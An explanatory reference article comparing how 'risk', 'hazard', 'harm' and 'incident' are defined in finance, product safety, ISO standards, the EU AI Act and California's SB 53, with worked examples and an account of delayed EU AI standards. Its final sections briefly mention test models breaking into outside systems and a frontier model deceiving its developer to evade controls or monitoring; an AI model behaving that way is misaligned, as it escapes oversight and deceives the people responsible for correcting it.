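# AI safety terms that mean something else in finance, engineering and law

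## How one word comes to have several professional meanings

People who write about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use many words that already had fixed meanings in finance, engineering and law, among them risk, threshold, robustness and safety case. Those fields still use the older meanings, so specialists can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Suppose a safety engineer and a company's risk manager inspect a new AI-controlled warehouse robot and agree that "the risk is low". Both use the word correctly, but the engineer means that the robot is unlikely to hurt anyone badly, while the manager means that it is unlikely to push the company's results away from its plans. The manager's meaning follows the management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. If the robot crushed one worker's hand a year, but an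 insurer paid and every parcel left on time, the manager could still call the risk low, although the engineer could not.

### Where a meaning gets fixed

Lawyers call a word a term of art when a profession, law or standard gives it a fixed meaning that can differ from everyday use. Dictionary.com's entry for *term of art* gives the examples of "set" in mathematics and "burden of proof" in law. The encyclopedia entry *Term of Art* uses double jeopardy, which in ordinary talk means any situation with two dangers but in law means a forbidden second trial for the same offence.

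Some of these meanings come only from a profession's practice. Mathematicians learn what a set is by doing mathematics, without a committee deciding the definition. An organisation may write down its practice when colleagues start to misunderstand each other. The British government's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) published a risk lexicon in 2021 because several definitions of risk, hazard and harm were in use. A panel of its own experts worked towards agreed wordings, and a panel of outside academics then did the same.

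A law usually defines its terms near the beginning, as the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, does in Article 3. Agencies and courts can also set a term's legal meaning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Definitions* (2024) explains to US congressional staff, and some of these sources carry more authority than others.

Most of the safety terms in this reference come from the vocabulary sections of technical standards. Two international bodies appear throughout, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. They jointly publish *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. Its vocabulary opens with the phrase "For the purposes of this document", so its definitions apply only to the guide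 itself. Other standards may define the same terms differently, and often do.

### Standards with legal effect

In Europe, a standard's vocabulary can acquire legal force. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. The Act dates from 2024, was amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and takes full effect in 2028. It places its heaviest duties for AI systems on "high-risk" ones, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It sets out what these systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, an approach the EU has used for product laws since 1985.

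A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. For AI, the request went to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee in June 2021. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Experts from industry, academia and civil society write the text, while Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

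EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to have its reference published in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a fundamental step towards compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Journal published the reference on 14 October. In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the other standards were late. For hiring tools and similar uses, the duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

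The members of the committee that drafts a standard help decide what words such as "risk" require of a company. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It cited a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The European Commission replied that it monitors the process and reviews the result, but that standardisation is a private activity whose technical content it may not dictate. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

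Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the Commission questioned about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, while general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of compliance. Developers who sign the code write their own Safety and Security Frameworks, which must describe, among other things, who in the company is responsible for each part of managing systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Much of the vocabulary of AI safety therefore appears in documents that the companies write themselves.

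### Harm, hazard and risk on a wet floor

Guide 51 defines the basic terms of product safety, which a wet floor can illustrate. Harm, such as a broken wrist, is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard, such as the water on the floor, is a potential source of harm. Someone who walks across the water is in a hazardous situation, and a slip is a hazardous event. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

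Some invented figures show why engineers distinguish hazard from risk. Suppose 200 people a day cross a wet hospital corridor, one crossing in a thousand ends in a slip, and one slip in ten breaks a bone. The expected number of fractures is 200 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.02 a day, or one every fifty days. If the same water were in a storeroom that two people a day cross, there would be one fracture every 5,000 days on average, or nearly fourteen years. The hazard is the same and a fracture is equally bad in both places, but the risk in the storeroom is a hundred times smaller because fewer people are exposed to the hazard. ISO and IEC also count the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of the probability, so a warning sign can reduce the risk. They do not specify how to combine probability with severity, so two assessors can both follow the definition and still rank a rare death and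 frequent bruises in opposite orders.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still occasionally injure someone. Because buyers may think "safe" means that no risk remains, ISO and IEC advise drafters to write "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

Even these definitions vary outside Guide 51. If a shop closes for an afternoon while someone mops the floor, and nobody falls, the lost takings can count as harm under OPSS's lexicon, which includes economic loss, but not under Guide 51. The AI Act extends harm to fundamental rights, so a system that unlawfully screens out job applicants does harm even if it injures no one. In French, the single word *risque* covers both hazard and risk, according to a note in the *risk* entry of IEC's electrotechnical vocabulary (IEC, 2013). The companion entry on hazard (IEC, 2013)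 translates "drowning hazard" as *risque de noyade*, so a French reader has to tell from context whether the phrase means the water itself or the chance of drowning.

### How the words reach AI

The simplest way this happens is that people copy an existing definition. IEC credits its definition of risk to the 1999 edition of Guide 51, and almost the same words appear in Article 3 of the AI Act and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier AI system is acceptably safe. Copying the wording leaves open what it covers. The paper treats it as well established that goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that misses part of what its designers want, is a hazard. It then raises the question of whether this is a hazard only in a system that is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming, a question that doesn't arise for a familiar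 hazard such as water on a floor.

Writers on AI also borrow the names of methods, and readers may trust the new use because the method worked in the old one. Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, for example, to list how each part of a machine can fail and trace what would follow. It suits hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. Khlaaf (2023) objects in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software fails because of its design, and that this is even more true of machine-learning models, so a part-by-part analysis can miss the failures that matter. She warns that misused safety terms can create "a false sense of safety". Her argument does not depend on whether anyone chose a term for its prestige, which is much harder to establish.

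Legislators reuse terms from other statutes. EU financial law used "systemic risk" for dangers to the financial system as a whole before the AI Act adopted the term with its own definition. A lawyer who knows the term from banking may assume that it implies contagion between institutions, which the AI Act's definition does not support.

Sometimes two fields use the same word without either having borrowed it from the other. The European Commission writes that a standardisation request "ensures alignment with the legal text", meaning that the standard will match the law. AI alignment researchers study whether what a system pursues matches what people intend or value. Both uses come from ordinary English. A shared word alone is no evidence that one field took it from another, though a copied definition often cites a source that anyone can check.

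### Testing whether a word made a difference

Differences in meaning are easy to find, and most of them do no damage. To separate the cases where a word changed something from those where a critic only supposes that it did, this reference puts three questions to each:

1. Did a text, a decision or a research result change?
2. Does the record name the word as a reason?
3. Would the dispute have existed had the two sides used different words?

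Here, "the record" means what the people involved wrote, either at the time or later to explain what happened, such as a judgment, an official's statement of reasons, or an author's correction to a paper.

The outcome of *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan*, an American pay case from 1974, depended on the meaning of one term. Corning paid men on the night shift more than women on the day shift. The law required equal pay for equal work under "similar working conditions", and the company argued that night and day were different conditions. One appeals court upheld a ruling in its favour. The Supreme Court held that "working conditions" in the statute covers only physical surroundings and hazards, not the time of day, and gave this as a reason for finding that Corning had broken the law. Corning could not have used that defence if Congress had written "surroundings and hazards".

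European AI standards are a less clear example. In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which the EU might have adopted. The European Commission decided that its "goals and definitions" did not fit the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and gave this as the reason for requesting a new standard, which became EN 18286. Definitions were therefore part of the stated reason for the change, but it is less clear that the word "risk" made the difference. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. A company can manage its own objectives well, whatever words it uses,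 without checking whether its product hurts people. The EU would therefore probably have needed a new standard even if ISO had used another word for risk.

Critics of confused terminology often claim more than they document. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that industry and academia confuse the two terms. One of their examples is a Microsoft list of AI harms that includes "inadequate fail-safes", which are at most a source of harm. They say this confusion may lead to "misguided legislation", but they name no such law. Their own definitions also differ from those in Guide 51. They treat harm as damage that has already occurred and risk as negative impacts that will occur, whereas in Guide 51 a harm can be in the future and a risk may never materialise.

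They also want lawmakers to deal with discrimination and privacy violations now, and to stop speculation about future catastrophes from crowding these problems out. This part of their complaint has little to do with vocabulary. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more urgent could accept all their definitions and still oppose them. A glossary will not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

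The two kinds of quarrel are hardest to separate when the word names a field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which governs how they use the word. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, yet in practice they often treat research on bias or misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to follow the broad definition because, they argue, a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear. They base this claim on how disciplines generally work and do not trace the effect through particular decisions. If researchers on bias gave their work a separate name, the dispute over priorities would remain, though whoever kept the word "safety" might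 get a hearing more easily.

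## Risk: harm to people or uncertainty for an organisation

At least three definitions of "risk" are relevant to AI. In finance, risk is the spread of possible returns. In ISO 31000, it is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and in product safety, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity. People who apply these definitions correctly can reach opposite decisions about the same system. The difference between the ISO 31000 and product-safety definitions also helped determine which standards a company can use to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

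### Three definitions

Investors usually measure risk by how widely an investment's returns may vary. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz used the variance of the return, which is the average squared distance from the expected return. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the return. Suppose a steady fund is equally likely to return 4% or 6% in a year, and a volatile fund is equally likely to lose 10% or gain 20%. Both have an expected return of 5%, but the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the steady fund and 15 for the volatile one. The possible gain of 20% adds as much to the volatile fund's risk as the possible loss of 10%, because each is 15 points from the expected return.

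Banks often want to know only how much they could lose, and for this they use value at risk (VaR). If L is the loss over a fixed period and α is a chosen probability, such as 99%, then

VaR_α(L) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

Value at risk (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest amount x for which the probability of losing no more than x is at least α. If a bank holds a €10 million portfolio whose daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, its one-day 99% VaR is about 2.33 × 1% × €10 million, or €233,000. The bank should expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but VaR doesn't measure how much more. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off.

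ISO 31000 covers objectives of any kind, financial or not. Its notes define an effect as a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. For a charity that plans to vaccinate 10,000 children, the chance that a manufacturer will donate extra doses is therefore part of the risk. The organisation chooses its own objectives. It also chooses how to measure the deviations, since ISO prescribes no formula.

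The AI Act's definition of risk, in Article 3(2), follows Guide 51 and does not include benefits. It covers harm to anyone, including people who never bought the product and have no dealings with the company that made it.

| | Finance | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The spread of returns, or the loss at a chosen probability (VaR) | Deviations from the expected that affect objectives | The probability and severity of harm |
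| Whose loss | The investor's or the bank's | The organisation's, measured against its own objectives | That of whoever suffers the harm |
| Whether gains count | Yes in the standard deviation; VaR concerns losses | Yes | No |

### One hiring tool, three calculations

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen 100,000 job applicants, and the tool unlawfully rejects 2,000 of them. The company estimates a 1% chance that a regulator will find out and fine it €1 million. Assume that fixing the tool would cost €200,000 and prevent all 2,000 unlawful rejections.

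A financial analyst would start with the expected fine, which is 1% of €1 million, or €10,000. The repair costs twenty times as much. The standard deviation of the fine is €1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about €99,500, so the company faces some risk in the financial sense. But its 99% VaR is zero, because there is a 99% probability that it will pay nothing. The VaR would still be zero if the possible fine were €100 million. A cautious company might repair the tool anyway, just as householders pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. A company that cared only about its average costs would repair it only if the chance of the fine rose above 20% or the fine rose above €20 million.

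Harm to the applicants affects this calculation only through the fine. If the tool harmed 20,000 people but the chance and size of the fine stayed the same, none of the figures would change.

Under ISO 31000 the answer depends on the company's objectives. If these are to fill its vacancies on time and within budget, its assessment will resemble the financial one, with the recruiters' saved hours on the positive side. If fair treatment of applicants is also an objective, the 2,000 rejections count as well. However, once the company knows that the tool wrongs two applicants in every hundred, it expects that rate, and a literal reader of the standard could take the rate as given and assess only the chance of a worse one. Most risk managers would probably compare the result with the objective instead. This problem doesn't arise in product safety, where a harm that is certain to happen has a probability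 of 100%.

A product-safety assessor considers the harm to applicants and ignores the fine. Each applicant faces a 2% probability of unlawful rejection, which amounts to 2,000 people, and the severity depends on what they lose, such as a job or equal treatment regardless of ethnicity or disability. The definition doesn't include a limit, so the assessor compares the risk with one that the company set in advance. If the limit was 0.5%, or 500 people, the company has to repair the tool or stop using it, even if no regulator would ever have found out. If the limit was 3%, the tool passes.

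The repair costs €100 for each wrongful rejection it prevents, while the expected fine is €5 per rejection. A company that looks only at its own finances therefore acts as though wronging an applicant cost €5.

Counting gains has some merit. Suppose that human recruiters used to reject 5,000 of the 100,000 unlawfully. Under ISO 31000's definition, a company that has fairness among its objectives can record the tool as an improvement. Under the product-safety definition, the risk is still 2%, and the comparison with the recruiters matters only later, when someone decides whether 2% is acceptable. Measuring the risk separately from that decision is still useful, because the 2,000 may include people whom the recruiters would have treated fairly and who don't benefit from the overall improvement.

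### People's safety as an objective

ISO's approach to risk can take harm to people into account. Under ISO 31000, an organisation is free to make people's safety one of its objectives, and the 2009 edition gave health and safety goals as an example. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations that follow it to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and societies, and to consider the results when they assess risk.

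The reply is correct about the definition. If the hiring company adopts the objective "reject no applicant unlawfully", the 2,000 rejections are a deviation from it, and the risk manager has to report them. But the company's managers can rank that objective below cost, or drop it at the next annual review, and still apply ISO 31000 correctly. Legislators who want to protect applicants from every company, including indifferent ones, can't leave that choice to the company. The Joint Research Centre likewise wanted the Act's standards to focus on risks to individuals in its 2024 brief.

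Legislators could keep ISO 31000's definition and still close the gap by requiring every provider to adopt health, safety and fundamental rights as objectives and forbidding it to trade them against profit. A company would then have to consider much the same harms as under the AI Act, though it could still weigh gains other than profit against them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the company or the law decides whose losses count.

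### A purpose-built European standard

In February 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on managing risk from AI, which they based on ISO 31000. That May, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. The deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. Adopting international standards would have saved time, since writing a standard from scratch can take years. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard in 2024, but adoption alone gave companies no presumption of compliance, because the Commission had not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

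The Joint Research Centre advised against relying on ISO and IEC's work for risk management, which it found took "a very different approach in terms of risk objectives and definitions". It recommended the harmonised standards for other EU product-safety laws as a better reference. It also objected on similar grounds to the international standards on data governance and quality management, so the disagreement affected three of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

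The brief also raises an objection unrelated to the meaning of "risk". A document that contains only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of compliance, because it sets no requirements for a company to meet. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, as its title states, so the Commission could not have relied on it as it stood, even if the standard had used the Act's definition word for word.

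ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, so the mismatch in aims and definitions mattered more in its case. The Commission requested a different standard because of that mismatch. The Joint Research Centre thought the European drafters could still reuse some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses.

Despite the decision, CEN and CENELEC were consulting their members in early 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers the work of the European committee on AI standards. The newsletter added that no one intended to harmonise it under the AI Act. A European company can therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work on AI, but it can't use the certificate to claim the Act's presumption of compliance.

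The committee wrote a new standard for risk management, and the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), appeared in May 2026 as prEN 18228. The committee based it on "product-safety-focused risk management" and gave risk the same two components as in the AI Act. The scope section states, "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations."

The drafters took several terms from medicine, where the person at risk is usually a patient and not the manufacturer. They adapted their definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which covers safety in standards for medical devices. The term "risk management file", meaning the records a provider must keep, comes from the European standard on risk management for those devices. Damage to property counts as harm only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

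The provider of the hiring tool would first set criteria for acceptable risk and identify hazards, such as training data that reflects an employer's past discrimination. It would then estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm is, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the tool goes on sale, the provider would keep collecting information about it and act on the findings. This assessment would not include the possible €1 million fine.

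CEN-CENELEC's purpose-built draft standard specifies whose harm a provider has to assess, but would still leave the provider considerable freedom to decide how much harm is acceptable. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying a level, so one provider might choose 0.5% and a competitor 3%. How much remaining risk the law itself should accept is a separate question.

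The draft has a one-page annex titled ISO 31000, which is informative, meaning that it adds no requirements. The annex on fundamental rights is five pages long.

The scope seems to have narrowed late in the drafting. In February 2026, ETUC's newsletter still described the draft as covering risks with possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but mentioned that a revised scope was awaiting approval. By May, the scope covered only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft included the sentence excluding risks faced by organisations. The newsletter gave no reason for the revision. The timing and wording suggest that it may have followed the Joint Research Centre's advice.

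National standards bodies then asked for comments on the draft. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), accepted them from 10 May to 9 July. The German body, DIN, held its enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, according to the catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

### Missed deadlines and a failed vote

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 they therefore shortened their procedure for the most delayed AI standards. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, and then a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate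 the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that a draft that passed its enquiry would skip the formal vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. The two bodies called this change exceptional and temporary.

The quality management standard, then numbered prEN 18286, was among the first drafts to reach an enquiry under the new procedure. It sets out how a provider should organise its work so that its high-risk systems comply with the Act. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Leon Smith explained that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which he described as product-safety regulation. National bodies could vote and comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. During the enquiry, the Commission pressed for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called "long-overdue".

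The draft failed the enquiry because too few national members voted for it and it also fell short when CEN and CENELEC weighted the votes by population, ETUC's newsletter reported. Members sent in 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. Because the draft had failed the enquiry, it also had to go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission cited the finished standard, EN 18286, in October, forty-one months after its original request.

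By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. On 19 November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once support such as harmonised standards was available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The final text, Regulation 2026/1744, set fixed dates instead. It delayed the rules for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws by a year, to 2 August 2028.

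The European Parliament adopted its position on this regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative record. Parliament's press release also dates the final vote to June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. Parliament's research service instead gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and the European Union published it in the Official Journal on 24 July.

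If the hiring tool in the example goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exemption with an earlier cut-off, so the postponement lets more tools benefit from it. The 2,000 rejections would still be unlawful, since the example assumes that they break existing law, but the company would avoid the Act's duty to look for such harm and reduce it.

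### How much of the delay came from the definition

The European Union's legislators gave their reasons in the regulation's preamble. Standards, guidance and other technical specifications were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators didn't mention a disagreement over the meaning of "risk". In the same regulation, they narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component", a term used in deciding which systems count as high-risk. They explained that the old wording was unclear and could bring too many systems under the heaviest duties. They left the definition of "risk" unchanged, which suggests they were content with the product-safety meaning. A mismatch with the international standards could still have slowed the people drafting the European ones.

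The Joint Research Centre explained the delays more directly in 2024, saying that members of the standards committee had found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. DIN's start date for its project on the risk management standard is consistent with that account. It lists 9 April 2024, eleven months after the Commission's request and only a year before the original deadline.

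An argument about a standard's scope can really be about the definition of risk. If committee members disagree about whether a risk standard should cover a company's losses or only harm to applicants, they are choosing between the definitions in ISO 31000 and Guide 51, even if nobody mentions either document. According to ETUC's newsletter, the committee's projects are confidential while work on them continues, so outsiders can't tell how many of the arguments were of this kind.

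Comparing subjects is a better test of whether the definition was the main cause of delay. If it was, standards should have arrived sooner on subjects where the definition mattered less. The Joint Research Centre thought that international work offered a usable starting point for transparency, robustness and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules). It objected to the focus on organisations in risk management, data governance and quality management. Yet quality management was the first subject to get a harmonised standard, and in October 2026 the other standards the Commission had requested were all still in development.

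The standard on logging, which covers the records that an AI system keeps of its own operation, also shows that using an international standard didn't guarantee speed. ISO and IEC led the work and developed the standard jointly with the Europeans, so there was no need for a separate European text. But according to ETUC's newsletter, its enquiry wasn't due to end until 10 February 2026, six months after the extended deadline. The comparison with quality management isn't perfect, because CEN and CENELEC may have put more effort into that subject than into others.

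The voting procedure caused part of the delay to EN 18286. National bodies from 34 countries, including several outside the EU, belong to CEN and CENELEC, and a draft needs broad support among them. Almost five months passed between the end of the failed enquiry and the close of the formal vote. By then the committee had already turned away from ISO/IEC 42001 and written a text based on the Act. Some members may have voted against the draft because they preferred the international approach, but ETUC reported only the number of comments, not their content.

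Guide 51's definition of risk doesn't solve the difficulty of assessing harm to fundamental rights. Engineers have long experience of estimating how often a machine will break someone's arm and how serious the injury will be. They have much less experience of rating the severity of an unlawful rejection or comparing it with a breach of privacy. The Joint Research Centre warned that drafters who started from product-safety standards would still have to add fundamental rights. The annex on fundamental rights in CEN-CENELEC's draft has separate parts on how the protection of rights varies and on how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. The problem comes from the Act's broad idea of harm, and the committee would have faced it whichever definition of risk it had chosen.

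The definition of risk therefore explains the choice of standards better than it explains the delay. It was part of the stated reason for replacing ISO/IEC 42001, and it supported the case for a new risk management standard. About twenty-five months passed between the start of DIN's project and the draft of May 2026. Sharing a definition with ISO might have shortened that period, but the committee would still have needed time to turn guidance into requirements and work out how to assess harm to fundamental rights.

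## Hazard, harm and incident: why counts of AI dangers do not add up

A regulator who wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous could start by counting the times it has gone wrong, but the total depends on whether the count includes near misses or only events that hurt someone. Engineers have separate words for the stages between a fault and an injury. Policymakers and security specialists use some of the same words for different stages, so counts from these fields can look comparable when they cover different kinds of events.

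### A near miss in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which emergency patients the doctors see first. The model underrates heart attacks when patients describe them as indigestion. A man having a heart attack says he has indigestion, and the model puts him near the bottom of the list. A nurse notices that he is grey and sweating and moves him to the top, and the doctors treat him in time.

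In Guide 51's terms, the hazard is the model's weakness, which exists before any patient arrives. The hazardous situation begins when the hospital relies on the model to rank a patient with these symptoms. The wrong ranking is the hazardous event, and the harm would have been damage to the man's heart while he waited. The nurse prevented that harm after the hazardous event had occurred. Guide 51 does not define "incident", and an engineer can describe the episode without the word.

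In January 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up an expert group to develop a common way of reporting AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the resulting definitions, which followed a review of more than thirty frameworks and depend on whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so it would call the man's wrong ranking a hazard.

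A safety engineer would find this odd, because the ranking is an event and a hazard is the source of such events. Perset and Aranda also count AI-related risks and elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards. Their term therefore covers the model's weakness, the wrong ranking it produced and the chance of another one. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is closer to the engineers' usage. The OECD's division still suits an analyst sorting news reports, who can usually find out whether anyone was hurt but not which part of the model failed.

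Other researchers count near misses as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. The paper offers this only as a working definition, since no consensus had emerged by July 2025.

In cybersecurity, an event can count as an incident without causing harm or being a near miss. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that a network provides. If an intruder read the hospital's patient records and did nothing with them, that would be an incident. The wrong ranking probably wouldn't be one, because the model was running normally on intact data.

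### What companies have to report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report every "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
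- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators did not change this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider must report a serious incident within fifteen days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or widespread infringements across member states.

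The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, so the wrong ranking qualifies. But it led to none of the four outcomes, so the provider doesn't have to report it. In one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, a similar case without the nurse, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

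Under the draft guidance, serious harm to health can include medical treatment that prevents a life-threatening injury or an impairment. If the nurse had noticed an hour later and the man had needed an extra operation to prevent lasting damage, the provider would probably have had to report the case, even if he recovered completely.

The answer also changes if the triage model is legally a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance is an incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. The regulation's definition of "serious incident", unlike the AI Act's, includes events that might have led to a death, so the manufacturer may have to report the near miss. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act limits its own reporting duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights.

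The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's reporting duty, but legislators later postponed the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The scope of this duty is uncertain. After models under test broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that one break-in by OpenAI's models was reportable but that future ones may not be.

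*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

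The fourth kind of incident doesn't require harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Developers have 15 days to report any of the four kinds, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The legislature narrowed this definition while considering the bill. In July 2025, the bill counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, lawmakers had limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025). Stealing a model's weights without injuring anyone would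 have triggered a report under the July text but doesn't under the final one.

This change of definition altered what companies must report. The committee explained the amendments, which also dropped independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty, as a response to opponents' concerns. The change is not attributed to a misunderstanding in the record. Lawmakers and lobbyists appear to have understood the first definition well enough, and the opponents wanted a less strict law.

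The table applies each definition to the triage error, on the assumption that the model is high-risk under the AI Act. The row on medical devices shows what would change if the model were also a medical device.

| Definition | The nurse catches the error | The man dies because he waited |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Hazardous event without harm | Harm |
| OECD | AI hazard | Serious AI incident |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* | Incident (near miss) | Incident (harm event) |
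| NIS 2 Directive | Probably not an incident | Probably not an incident |
| Medical Device Regulation | Incident, and possibly a serious one | Serious incident |
| AI Act | Not a serious incident | Serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident |

California's SB 53 would not count even the death as a critical safety incident, because a bad ranking is not a loss of control and a hospital's triage model is unlikely to be a frontier model. But if a frontier model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, the deception can count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, while the OECD would class it as a hazard at most.

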